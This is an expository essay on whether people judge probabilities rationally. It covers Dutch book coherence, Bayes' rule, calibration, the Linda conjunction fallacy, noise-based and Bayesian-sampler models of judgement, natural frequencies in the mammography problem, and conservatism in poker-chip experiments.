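# Can People Judge Probabilities Rationally? The Evidence from Lotteries and Trust in Advisers

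## What counts as a rational probability judgement

A probability judgement is an estimate of how likely something is, such as rain tomorrow or a lottery win. People make such estimates all the time, usually without numbers, and act on them when they insure a house or agree to an operation. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have long argued about whether people do this rationally. In 1967 the psychologists Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles and concluded that statistical theory gives a good first approximation of how people draw inferences. Within a few years the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were reporting systematic errors. This led to a dispute that continues today, which Gerd Gigerenzer, who took part in it, recounts in *The rationality wars* (2024).

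Lotteries are a good way to study whether people judge probabilities rationally, because researchers can calculate the odds and measure how far a choice departs from them. Advisers matter because most people get most of their probabilities from someone else. Saying whether people judge well or badly requires a standard, and there are several.

### Degrees of belief and the sure loss

"Probability" has two common meanings. It can be a frequency, such as 3 wet days out of 20, or a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the second meaning applies easily to a single event, such as rain this afternoon.

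Philosophers use bets to put a number on a degree of belief. For example, someone whose degree of belief that it will rain today is 0.6 should consider 60 cents a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't.

A person's degrees of belief are coherent when they agree with one another under the rules of probability. No probability falls below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. So rain and no rain must add up to 1. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) has a simple case of what happens when they don't. A person pays 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will win. The person has paid $1.10 for $1 and is 10 cents down whatever the weather.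 (Had the two beliefs added up to 0.9, an opponent could have bought both tickets from the person for 90 cents and collected the dollar.)

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A Dutch book is possible whenever betting prices break the rules of probability. Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955 that none is possible when the prices follow those rules, given some limits on which bets count.

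It is less clear what this proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the objections. One is that people can decline to bet. Another is that incoherence can also lead to sure gains, since the person in the example could have sold the two tickets for $1.10 and made a sure 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that people accept any bet that looks fair to them or better than fair. Under that assumption, coherent people also take sure gains when offered them, but only incoherent people can be led into a sure loss.

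Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who started the argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and that interpretation withstands the objections better. The person in the example is inconsistent because they value a guaranteed dollar at $1.10, and the 10-cent loss is a symptom of this. Such losses may also be rare. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on violations of coherence and related rules, and found no evidence that the violations made people lose money, harmed their health or shortened their lives. This doesn't show that the violations are harmless, but it does count against treating every incoherence as a practical disaster.

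Each ticket looked fair to its buyer, meaning that its expected value seemed to be zero. Expected value is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the 60-cent ticket, a 0.6 chance of gaining 40 cents and a 0.4 chance of losing 60 cents give an expected value of 24 − 24 = 0 cents. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero.

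Unlike coherence, which is a standard for beliefs, expected value is a standard for choices, and it is easier to dispute. Economists usually replace the money with its worth to the person, which they call utility. The psychologist Lola Lopes pointed out in 1981 that someone might hesitate over a single coin toss for a gain of $2,000 or a loss of $1,000, yet accept a hundred such tosses. Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended utility theory against her argument. Either way, a person who turns down a favourable bet may have judged its probabilities correctly.

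### Revising a belief

Bayes' rule, which follows from the rules of probability, fixes how much a new piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance for, four against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a hypothesis is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

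Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease. A test always detects it, but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person tests positive. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 999, and the likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 5%, or 20. The posterior odds are therefore 20 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same answer, since about 51 of every 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill. The test is strong evidence, but the probability is still low because the disease is so rare. Many people ignore this rarity, called the base rate, and answer 95%.

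### Calibration and the Brier score

Coherence and Bayes' rule are about how beliefs fit together, while calibration is about how well they match what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that got a 30% forecast, on about 70% of the days that got a 70% forecast, and so on.

Calibration alone is a low standard for probability judgements. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on how to outdo a rival forecaster, describes two well-calibrated forecasters in a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while the other gives 50% every day. Only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

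The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) addressed meteorologists' long dispute over how to grade forecasts. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and these outcomes, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0, and the second, who is off by 0.5 every day, scores 0.25.

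The score splits exactly into two parts. The calibration part measures how far each forecast lies from the frequency of rain on the days it was given. The refinement part measures how mixed those days were between wet and dry. A third forecaster has the pattern backwards and gives 0% on the wet days and 100% on the dry ones.

| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
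| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% on wet days, 100% on dry days | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### How the standards come apart

The backwards forecaster is coherent. The probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1 every day, so a bookmaker could not use logic alone to find bets that guarantee the forecaster a loss. A bookmaker who had watched the weather for a week, however, would make a lot of money by betting against the forecasts. Coherence rules out some combinations of beliefs, but it does not determine which of the remaining ones are true.

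People can also be calibrated without being coherent. In the same climate, someone who always gives 50% to rain and 52% to dry weather is within two percentage points of the true frequencies, but will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1. The incoherence can be much larger. A person could answer "Will it rain?" with the first forecaster's 100% and 0%, and "Will it stay dry?" with 50% every day. Both sets of answers are exactly calibrated, but on odd days they add up to 150%.

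In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns the result of each forecast before making the next must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This certainty can conflict with the forecaster's record. Suppose that every evening the forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. That judgement already takes into account everything they know, including past misses, so they must regard the results as a series of fair coin tosses. Even if the maximum has exceeded the named figure on 80% of days so far, they must still put the chance that it will do so tomorrow at a half, because they chose the figure to make the two outcomes equally likely.

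Dawid shows that it is incoherent to raise the next forecast in response to that record. He adds that forecasters are seldom well calibrated in practice and that no realistic forecaster would be so sure of being well calibrated. A person who learns from a poor track record can therefore violate coherence while improving their calibration.

### Three traditions

The heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Kahneman and Tversky founded in the 1970s, counts reasoning as rational if it follows logic, probability theory and decision theory. People often use rules of thumb (heuristics) instead, such as judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. These often give reasonable answers but sometimes lead to large, predictable errors, such as rating a combination of two events as more probable than one of them alone.

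In Gigerenzer's tradition, known as ecological rationality, a way of thinking is rational if it works in the environment where people use it. Gigerenzer built on the work of the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, and limits the rules of probability to what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where a person knows every possible outcome in advance. Elsewhere, a simple rule can work better. For example, someone guessing which of two cities is larger can use the most reliable clue that tells them apart and ignore the rest. Gigerenzer reports that such rules have predicted more accurately than complex linear models in some settings, because estimating fewer quantities leaves less room for error when data are scarce.

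A looser third family of accounts holds that people reason soundly within limits. In one version the limit is effort, and "rational" means making the best use of limited means. Savage worried that his theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's answer, that limited procedures are fully optimal once the cost of computation is included. In the other version the limit is noise, and a judgement is rational if the method behind it is sound, even when the information it uses contains random errors. Suppose a person estimates how often it rains by recalling past days, and misremembers one day in ten at random, wet as dry or dry as wet. If it rains on 5% of days, the estimates will average 14%, so a sound method still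 produces a systematic error.

### An attempt to end the "rationality wars"

In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argued that the first two traditions hardly disagree about how rational people are. They treated Gigerenzer as an ally of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that natural selection equipped people with specialised mechanisms for reasoning. They said that both sides' rhetoric had gone further than their core claims. To compare those claims, they asked whether rationality is being assessed in people's answers or in the mental mechanisms behind them, and then applied four standards: agreement with probability theory, accuracy on the problems people actually meet, accuracy on the problems the mechanisms evolved to handle, and being the best possible given the constraints. They found no central claim,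 under any of these standards, that one side asserted and the other denied.

They are most convincing on the first standard. When researchers gave staff and students at Harvard Medical School a version of the disease problem in percentages, 18% gave an answer close to 2%. Cosmides and Tooby reworded it in whole numbers of people, and 76% of their subjects got it right. They presented this as good statistical reasoning reappearing. But as Samuels and colleagues point out, it is an improvement only if the earlier answers were worse by the standards of probability theory, which is what Kahneman and Tversky had been saying. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that frequencies help, and claimed to have discovered this themselves.

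The philosophers find no dispute over the evolved problems because the heuristics-and-biases researchers had said nothing about them, but that silence is only weak evidence of agreement.

Samuels and colleagues also list disputes that their argument does not settle. One is whether a word problem has a single correct answer or whether people can reasonably apply probability theory to it in several ways. Another is whether "judging by resemblance" explains an error or is too vague to test. A third is whether the rules of probability apply to single events at all. Gigerenzer has argued that for a strict frequentist they don't, so no judgement about a single event can break them. The philosophers reply that, if so, the right response to "How probable is it that this woman is a bank teller?" would be "Huh?", and that people who confidently give a number are still making some sort of mistake.

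Gigerenzer replied in 2024 that Samuels and colleagues had missed the point by asking how rational people are, when he had been arguing about what rationality consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality also rejects their attempt to reconcile the two sides, on the grounds that the disagreements are substantive and that loose use of the word "rational" hides them. This seems right as far as it goes. Samuels and colleagues show that the two sides reach much the same verdict once the standard is fixed, but that leaves open which standard people ought to meet.

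According to the encyclopedia, however, Gigerenzer and his allies also rely on coherence, the standard they want to give less weight. Consulting the most reliable clue first requires a consistent ranking of clues, and that consistency is a coherence requirement.

The dispute matters less for lotteries. Gigerenzer names them, along with roulette, as examples of small worlds with known probabilities, the only setting where he readily accepts the rules of probability. Advice about an illness or an investment often concerns situations outside these small worlds.

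## How people judge single events and combinations of events

Outside lotteries, researchers often don't know the correct probability of an event, but they can still check whether a person's probabilities are coherent. The simplest check uses the conjunction rule: "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, because A happens every time both happen. Psychologists call breaking this rule the conjunction fallacy.

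### The Linda problem

The best-known test is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judged how probable it was that Linda is a bank teller, and how probable it was that she is both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

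Tversky and Kahneman expected people to make the error when separate groups judged the two statements, and to notice it when the same people saw both. Seeing both made no difference, so they tried increasingly obvious versions of the problem.

| Task | Participants | Judged "feminist bank teller" more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements, including these two | 88 undergraduates | 89% |
| Rank the same eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
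| Pick the more probable of the two | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

They proposed that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. Other students ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted each one, and their ranking was almost the same as the ranking by probability (a correlation of 0.98). When the question mentioned only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

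Experts made the error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors questions such as which symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was likely to have. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one (partial paralysis and shortness of breath, for example) as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

Another experiment was a small lottery based on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Players picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared on consecutive rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, whose mix of colours is closer to what the die usually produces.

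### Do people misread the question?

Critics replied that participants may have answered a different question from the one the psychologists meant. A reader who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" could take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On that reading, the usual answer breaks no rule of probability. Participants might also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and people sometimes use "and" loosely.

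Several of the original results count against the explanation that people misunderstand the wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 doctors how they had understood a symptom, and 60 said they took it to be one among others, not the only one. The die game used neither "probable" nor "and". Later experimenters removed the ambiguity by offering all three possibilities (A, A and B, A without B) or by asking for bets in which the meaning of "and" was clear. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) put the error rates in such experiments at 10% to 50%. In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) also conclude from the replications that clearer wording reduces the error but rarely eliminates it.

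Asking for counts of people has a similar effect. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and to 11% when they also asked how many were over 55. Counts seem to help people see that one group lies inside the other, but they don't always help. When Costello asked 83 people about the weather in Ireland, 49% of the answers about combinations contained the error, and asking about days out of 100 instead of a probability made little difference.

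So misreading probably accounts for part of the 85% in the Linda problem, but a substantial error rate remains when the question is clear.

### Counting memories with mistakes

Costello and Watts argue that people could make these errors while following probability theory. In their model, as in the earlier example of someone who misremembers rainy days, a person counts remembered cases and sometimes misreads one.

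Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 30 of them cold. They go through the days and misread each one with probability d = 0.1, taking a cold day for a mild one or the reverse. On average they count 27 of the 30 cold days and wrongly add 7 of the 70 others, so they arrive at 34. In general,

average estimate of A = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

The person judges "cold and windy" the same way, by counting the days that were both rather than combining their separate estimates for cold and windy.

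| Event | True number of days in 100 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 30 | 34 |
| Windy | 80 | 74 |
| Cold and windy | 20 | 26 |
| Cold or windy, or both | 90 | 82 |

Every estimate moves towards 50, because people have more chances to add a case of an uncommon event by mistake than to miss one, and the reverse is true for a common event. Psychologists had long known that people's estimates avoid the extremes.

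The model also explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. The estimate for each part includes its own d, so if someone divides an event into four separate parts, the four estimates will on average add up to 30 points more than the estimate for the whole. An event and its opposite are an exception, since one estimate rises by as much as the other falls. In the example, "cold" averages 34 and "not cold" averages 66, for a total of 100.

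Conjunction errors occur because individual answers vary. The average estimates in the table are in the right order, with 34 for cold and 26 for cold and windy. But the person misreads different days each time, so the estimate for cold and windy will exceed the estimate for cold about 2% of the time. If 28 of the 30 cold days were also windy, the two true figures would be much closer and the error would occur about 31% of the time.

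This fits another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They asked whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the combination. Only 29% did when the combination was one man having had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man being over 55. Most men who have had heart attacks are older, so the first combination is nearly as common as heart attacks alone, while the second is much rarer. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to the causal link between age and heart attacks, but the noise model predicts a difference in the same direction.

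### Sums in which the noise cancels

A better test is to find a combination of answers in which the noise should disappear. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

because adding the cold days to the windy days counts the days that were both twice. The true figures in the table give 30 + 80 − 20 − 90 = 0. The distorted estimates give 34 + 74 − 26 − 82, which is also 0. Each estimate contains one d, and two of them are added and two subtracted. What remains is the true sum, which is zero, multiplied by (1 − 2d). The average should therefore be zero however noisy a person's memory is.

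In the Irish weather data, which covered 12 pairs of events, the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The sums were no further from zero for people who made many conjunction errors than for people who made few. In a second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs of events, the same sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should also equal zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasise the pooled average of −0.01, but pooling lets two deviations of about four points in opposite directions offset each other.

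They also tested sums that should leave a remainder of d. For example, people's estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold but not windy" should together exceed their estimate for "cold" by d. Four such sums averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two others, which should leave 2d, averaged 48.7 and 52.7. These results are close to the predicted pattern, and the four-point misses look small by comparison. The results also imply a lot of noise, since a d of 0.25 means that people misread one memory in four.

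A rule of thumb could also explain the cancellation, although Costello and Watts conclude that only a process that follows probability theory would make the biases balance. For example, people might judge "A and B" by averaging the two separate probabilities, with three quarters of the weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" with three quarters of the weight on the higher one. For probabilities of 30% and 80%, the answers are 42.5% and 67.5%. Both pairs add up to 110%, so subtracting one from the other again gives zero. The same rule leaves 35 percentage points in each of the four sums that should leave d, and 70 in each of the two that should leave 2d.

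The frequency of conjunction errors is better evidence against averaging. The average of two different numbers is always higher than the lower one, so a person who averaged without noise would almost always make a conjunction error. Even with noise, averaging implies errors at least half the time. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) cites studies in which people reliably made errors less than half the time. The noise model allows this when the two probabilities are far apart.

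### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu and colleagues propose that estimates move towards 50% because people make a sensible correction for having little evidence. Someone at a fair wonders whether they can knock a coconut off its stand. They remember or imagine a few throws, and count the successes. If they bring only one throw to mind and it succeeds, a simple proportion gives a 100% chance of success, which is far too confident. In the Bayesian sampler, the person starts with a mild expectation that either result is possible, and combines it with the count:

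estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of throws that come to mind, and S is the number that succeed. β is the strength of the starting expectation, which works like adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3. Under this formula, a person doesn't conclude that something is impossible because it has never happened to them. With the same β, 98 losing lottery tickets give an estimated chance of winning of 1 in 100, which is far too high for a real jackpot.

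On average, the estimate is

N / (N + 2β) × P(A) + β / (N + 2β)

This is the noise formula with d equal to β / (N + 2β). Someone with β = 1 who recalls eight cases (N = 8) has a d of 0.1 and would produce the whole weather table above without misreading anything. The cancelling sums are therefore not evidence for one model over the other.

Conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty, can distinguish the noise model from the Bayesian sampler. In the noise model, a person counts the frosty days and finds the share that were also icy, but can misread whether a day was frosty or icy. In the Bayesian sampler, they bring only frosty days to mind and apply the model's usual formula. Some sums that include conditional probabilities should equal zero. The noise model still predicts an average of zero for these sums, whereas the Bayesian sampler predicts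 a positive average when two rare events usually occur together and a negative average when two common events usually do.

Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about English weather, using "icy" and "frosty" as the rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as the common pair. Of the four sums they tested for each pair, all four were above zero for the rare pair and three were below zero for the common pair, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. This model was also the best fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 students. In another experiment, which used less closely related pairs of events, it was the best fit for 52 of 84 students.

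The results were less clear when Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to each individual answer. The Bayesian sampler did better assuming people bring no more than 17 cases to mind. If they bring more, the two models did about equally well in one experiment and the noise model did better in the other. Zhu and colleagues also note that adding their treatment of conditional probabilities to the noise model would give it the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler. Their experiments are good evidence about how people judge conditional probabilities, but they don't settle whether caution or faulty memory shifts the estimates.

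### Why more than half get Linda wrong

Random noise does not easily explain how often people make the error in the Linda problem. If people misread "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" equally often, then even in the worst case, where the two are equally common, the estimates scatter around the same average and people rate the combination higher at most half the time. Costello and Watts acknowledge this 50% limit and argue that experiments free of confounding factors generally stay at or below it. But 57% of students made the error even with the "whether or not" wording, and 65% did so when betting real money on the die.

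They later replied, as Zhu and colleagues describe, that judgments of combinations are noisier than judgments of single events. Suppose that Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller, and that d is 0.1 for the single statement but 0.2 for the combination. The average estimates are then 14% and 22.4%. The combination now has the higher average, so most people will make the error. The Bayesian sampler gets the same result by assuming that people bring fewer cases to mind for a combination, since each one takes more work to check. With β = 1, eight cases for the single statement and three for the combination give the same averages.

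Huang and colleagues raise several objections to this reply:

- Extra noise moves a combination towards 50%, so it raises low probabilities but lowers high ones. Other researchers have found conjunction errors among high probabilities too.
- The model also moves impossible events towards 50%. Nobody's estimate of the chance that a flying cat made of cheese is outside the house needs to rise above zero.
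- It seems wasteful to gather a new set of memories for each question. A person who used the same set for both, and read it the same way, would never make the error.

They also argue that the model can't explain why some people rate a combination of two events as more likely than either event. With extra noise, the model can explain this if the events are rare and nearly always occur together.

Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, so she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of them. Errors in counting memories might explain a wrong estimate, but not why people prefer a bad argument to a good one. In the die game, where the logic may be easier to see, 76% of another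 group chose the correct argument. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep", and they rejected the idea that people's beliefs are coherent but disturbed by error.

### Recent comparisons

In a 2025 paper in *Psychological Review*, Huang and colleagues collected 78 judgements from each of 1,162 people about election results in different states. They compared the Bayesian sampler with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. In the quantum model, the probability of "A and B" can depend on which event a person considers first. Someone who starts by thinking of Linda as a feminist may then find it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. A second part of the model turns this inner probability into a stated number through a gradual, noisy process.

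The model fitted nearly half of the participants (576) significantly better when it allowed such order effects, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Letting the Bayesian sampler use fewer cases for combinations significantly improved the fit for only 0.6%. This is a serious problem for the reply about extra noise, at least for these questions. People also overestimated probabilities in general, which neither older model can produce because both lower high probabilities as much as they raise low ones.

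Huang and Busemeyer compared all three models on a further set of sums and found that the quantum model did best, though it too had limitations. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer errors of every kind measured, and the quantum model matched this trend most closely.

A good fit doesn't establish that people follow quantum rules. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, proved that a sufficiently general classical model can reproduce any data from a sequence of decisions, although the standard Bayesian models cannot. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026), a review of the wider field, warns that quantum models of judgement are flexible enough to fit existing data without making distinctive predictions, and recommends testing them on new data with preregistered predictions. Huang and colleagues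 did test how well their model generalised, and the version with order effects did better than the version without them, but the evidence for order effects is stronger than the evidence that quantum theory explains them.

### A sound method with wrong answers

If Costello and Watts are right, a systematic error doesn't show that a person is using the wrong rule. In Samuels and colleagues' terms, the mechanism that produces a person's judgments could follow probability theory even when the judgments violate it.

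However, people act on their answers. With d = 0.1, someone whose memories imply a 1% chance of a flood will estimate it at 10.8% on average, and may pay more than ten times the fair price for insurance. Under the noise model, an adviser who knew the person's d could correct the average estimate by subtracting d and dividing by (1 − 2d), which turns 10.8% back into 1%. No such formula would recover the probability from an answer based on how much Linda resembles a feminist.

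The Bayesian sampler supports a stronger defence of people's rationality, since moving estimates from small samples towards 50% makes them more accurate on average, though somewhat less coherent. But Zhu and colleagues caution against concluding that people are as rational as they could be. Using the same starting expectation for single events and combinations commits a person to inconsistent beliefs. A different starting expectation would avoid this and be about as easy to use, and people who had it would not make conjunction errors more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may use the simpler, shared expectation because in real life it is often unclear whether something is a single event or a combination.

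Both defences also take the remembered or imagined cases as given. A person can count them correctly and still be wrong if some kinds of case come to mind more easily than others. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students gave a median of 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, even though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place.

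## How people revise a probability when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule specifies how much a person should change a probability when new evidence arrives. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving them word problems that include all the figures, or by showing them evidence one piece at a time. For decades, people seemed to ignore what they knew beforehand in the word problems but to hold on to it too firmly in the step-by-step experiments.

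### The mammography problem

Suppose that 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 9.6, or about 8.3. The posterior odds are therefore 8.3 to 99, which is a probability of 7.8%. The same calculation is easier to follow in whole women. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces the counts that Gigerenzer and his colleague Hoffrage used in 1995:

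| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 95 | 895 | 990 |
| Total | 103 | 897 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer. Someone who answers 80% has confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. Someone who uses both facts about the test but leaves out the 1% gets 89%. Psychologists call this second mistake base-rate neglect.

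Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because they already reflect how rare cancer is. The 8 is small because only 10 women had cancer. "80 out of 100 women with cancer" and "96 out of 1,000 women without it" are also counts, but each starts from a new group of women, so the reader still has to account for the 1% separately.

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, combined 90 results from 30 papers and found that people did better on average with natural frequencies, which are counts, than with probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report from the published version of that meta-analysis that 4% of participants found the right answer with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about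 three quarters still got the problem wrong even with counts. Natural frequencies also helped professionals, including doctors, lawyers and managers.

These averages are far below the 76% that Cosmides and Tooby reported for their reworded disease problem. Their summary, on the website of the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, gives success rates of 12–36% for questions about a single event and up to 92% when the same questions are stated as frequencies. They argue that the mind evolved to work with counts, because a hunter-gatherer could remember rain on 6 of the last 10 days but never came across a "60% chance of rain".

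The later evidence doesn't fit this argument well. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* found that letting people move cards around while they worked on a problem improved their answers with natural frequencies, but also with single-event probabilities, which an inborn mechanism for counts should not be able to use. A simpler explanation for much of the benefit of natural frequencies is that part of the arithmetic is already done, though the reader still has to see that the answer is 8 out of 8 + 95.

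Weber and colleagues studied how people go wrong on problems stated in counts. In one problem, 10 people in 100,000 are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990. The probability that someone with fresh needle marks is addicted is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5%. Many participants converted the counts into percentages, so they had to do the harder calculation that using counts is meant to avoid. Weber and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from school, where German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities and may come to think that counts aren't proper mathematics.

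### Bags of poker chips

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan used a different kind of problem. One bag contains 70 red poker chips and 30 blue ones, and another contains 30 red and 70 blue. A coin toss decides which bag the experimenter uses. The experimenter then shows the participant 12 chips from that bag, one at a time, returning each chip before drawing the next. After each chip, the participant estimates the probability that the chips are coming from the mostly red bag.

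Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same number, so only the difference between the number of red and blue chips matters. With eight red chips and four blue ones, the difference is four, the odds are about 30 to 1, and the probability is 97%.

People usually moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism. In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) quote Edwards's 1968 conclusion that opinion change is orderly, "but it is insufficient in amount".

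Kahneman and Tversky challenged this in 1972 with a written version of the task. Participants read about a sample already drawn from one of two decks of cards and gave a single answer. The study tested whether people respond to the surplus of one kind of card over the other, as they should, or to the proportions in the sample. Suppose two thirds of the cards in one deck are marked X, compared with one third in the other. A sample of four Xs and two other cards justifies a probability of 80% that it came from the first deck, while eight Xs and four others justify 94%, although the proportions are identical. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people evaluating evidence are "not Bayesian at all".

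The following year they told people that a group contained 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, and asked them to judge from short personality sketches whether each member was a lawyer or an engineer. From problems like this they concluded that people give base rates too little weight, although Edwards's results had suggested the opposite.

### How both errors can occur together

An equation that Grether introduced in 1980 allows researchers to measure the two errors separately. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into an addition, and each term can then have its own weight:

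log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

Bayes' rule requires a = 1 and b = 1. If a is below 1, the person responds too little to the evidence. If b is below 1, they give too little weight to the base rate, and at b = 0 they ignore it.

The table gives the answers of four imaginary people to the two problems.

| Weight on evidence (a) | Weight on base rate (b) | Mostly red bag, after 8 red and 4 blue | Cancer, after a positive mammogram |
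|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 84% | 3% |
| 1 | 0 | 97% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 22% |

The last person makes both errors. In the bag problem the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and b has no effect. Only the weak response to evidence shows, so the person looks conservative. In the mammography problem the prior odds are extreme. The person gives the test too little weight but still ends up with almost three times the correct probability, because they also underweight the rarity of cancer. Edwards and Kahneman could therefore have been studying people who reason the same way, but with different problems.

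Most of the evidence on *a* comes from bag experiments. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews these experiments, including 500 sets of results from 21 papers that used the simplest design, with two possible bags and two colours. It finds that "Underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias", meaning that *a* is usually below 1, and that the shortfall grows as the evidence gets stronger. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports new experiments of this kind, and its results for strong evidence agree with the studies Benjamin reviewed. For the strongest evidence in the new experiments, *a* was about two thirds.

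In one of their experiments, 500 people tried to identify a deck from among two, three or four equally likely ones, so the base rate (1/2, 1/3 or 1/4) was easy to see. The average b was 0.98, very close to the correct value of 1, though it was lower when the evidence was strong. Base-rate neglect therefore varies a lot from task to task.

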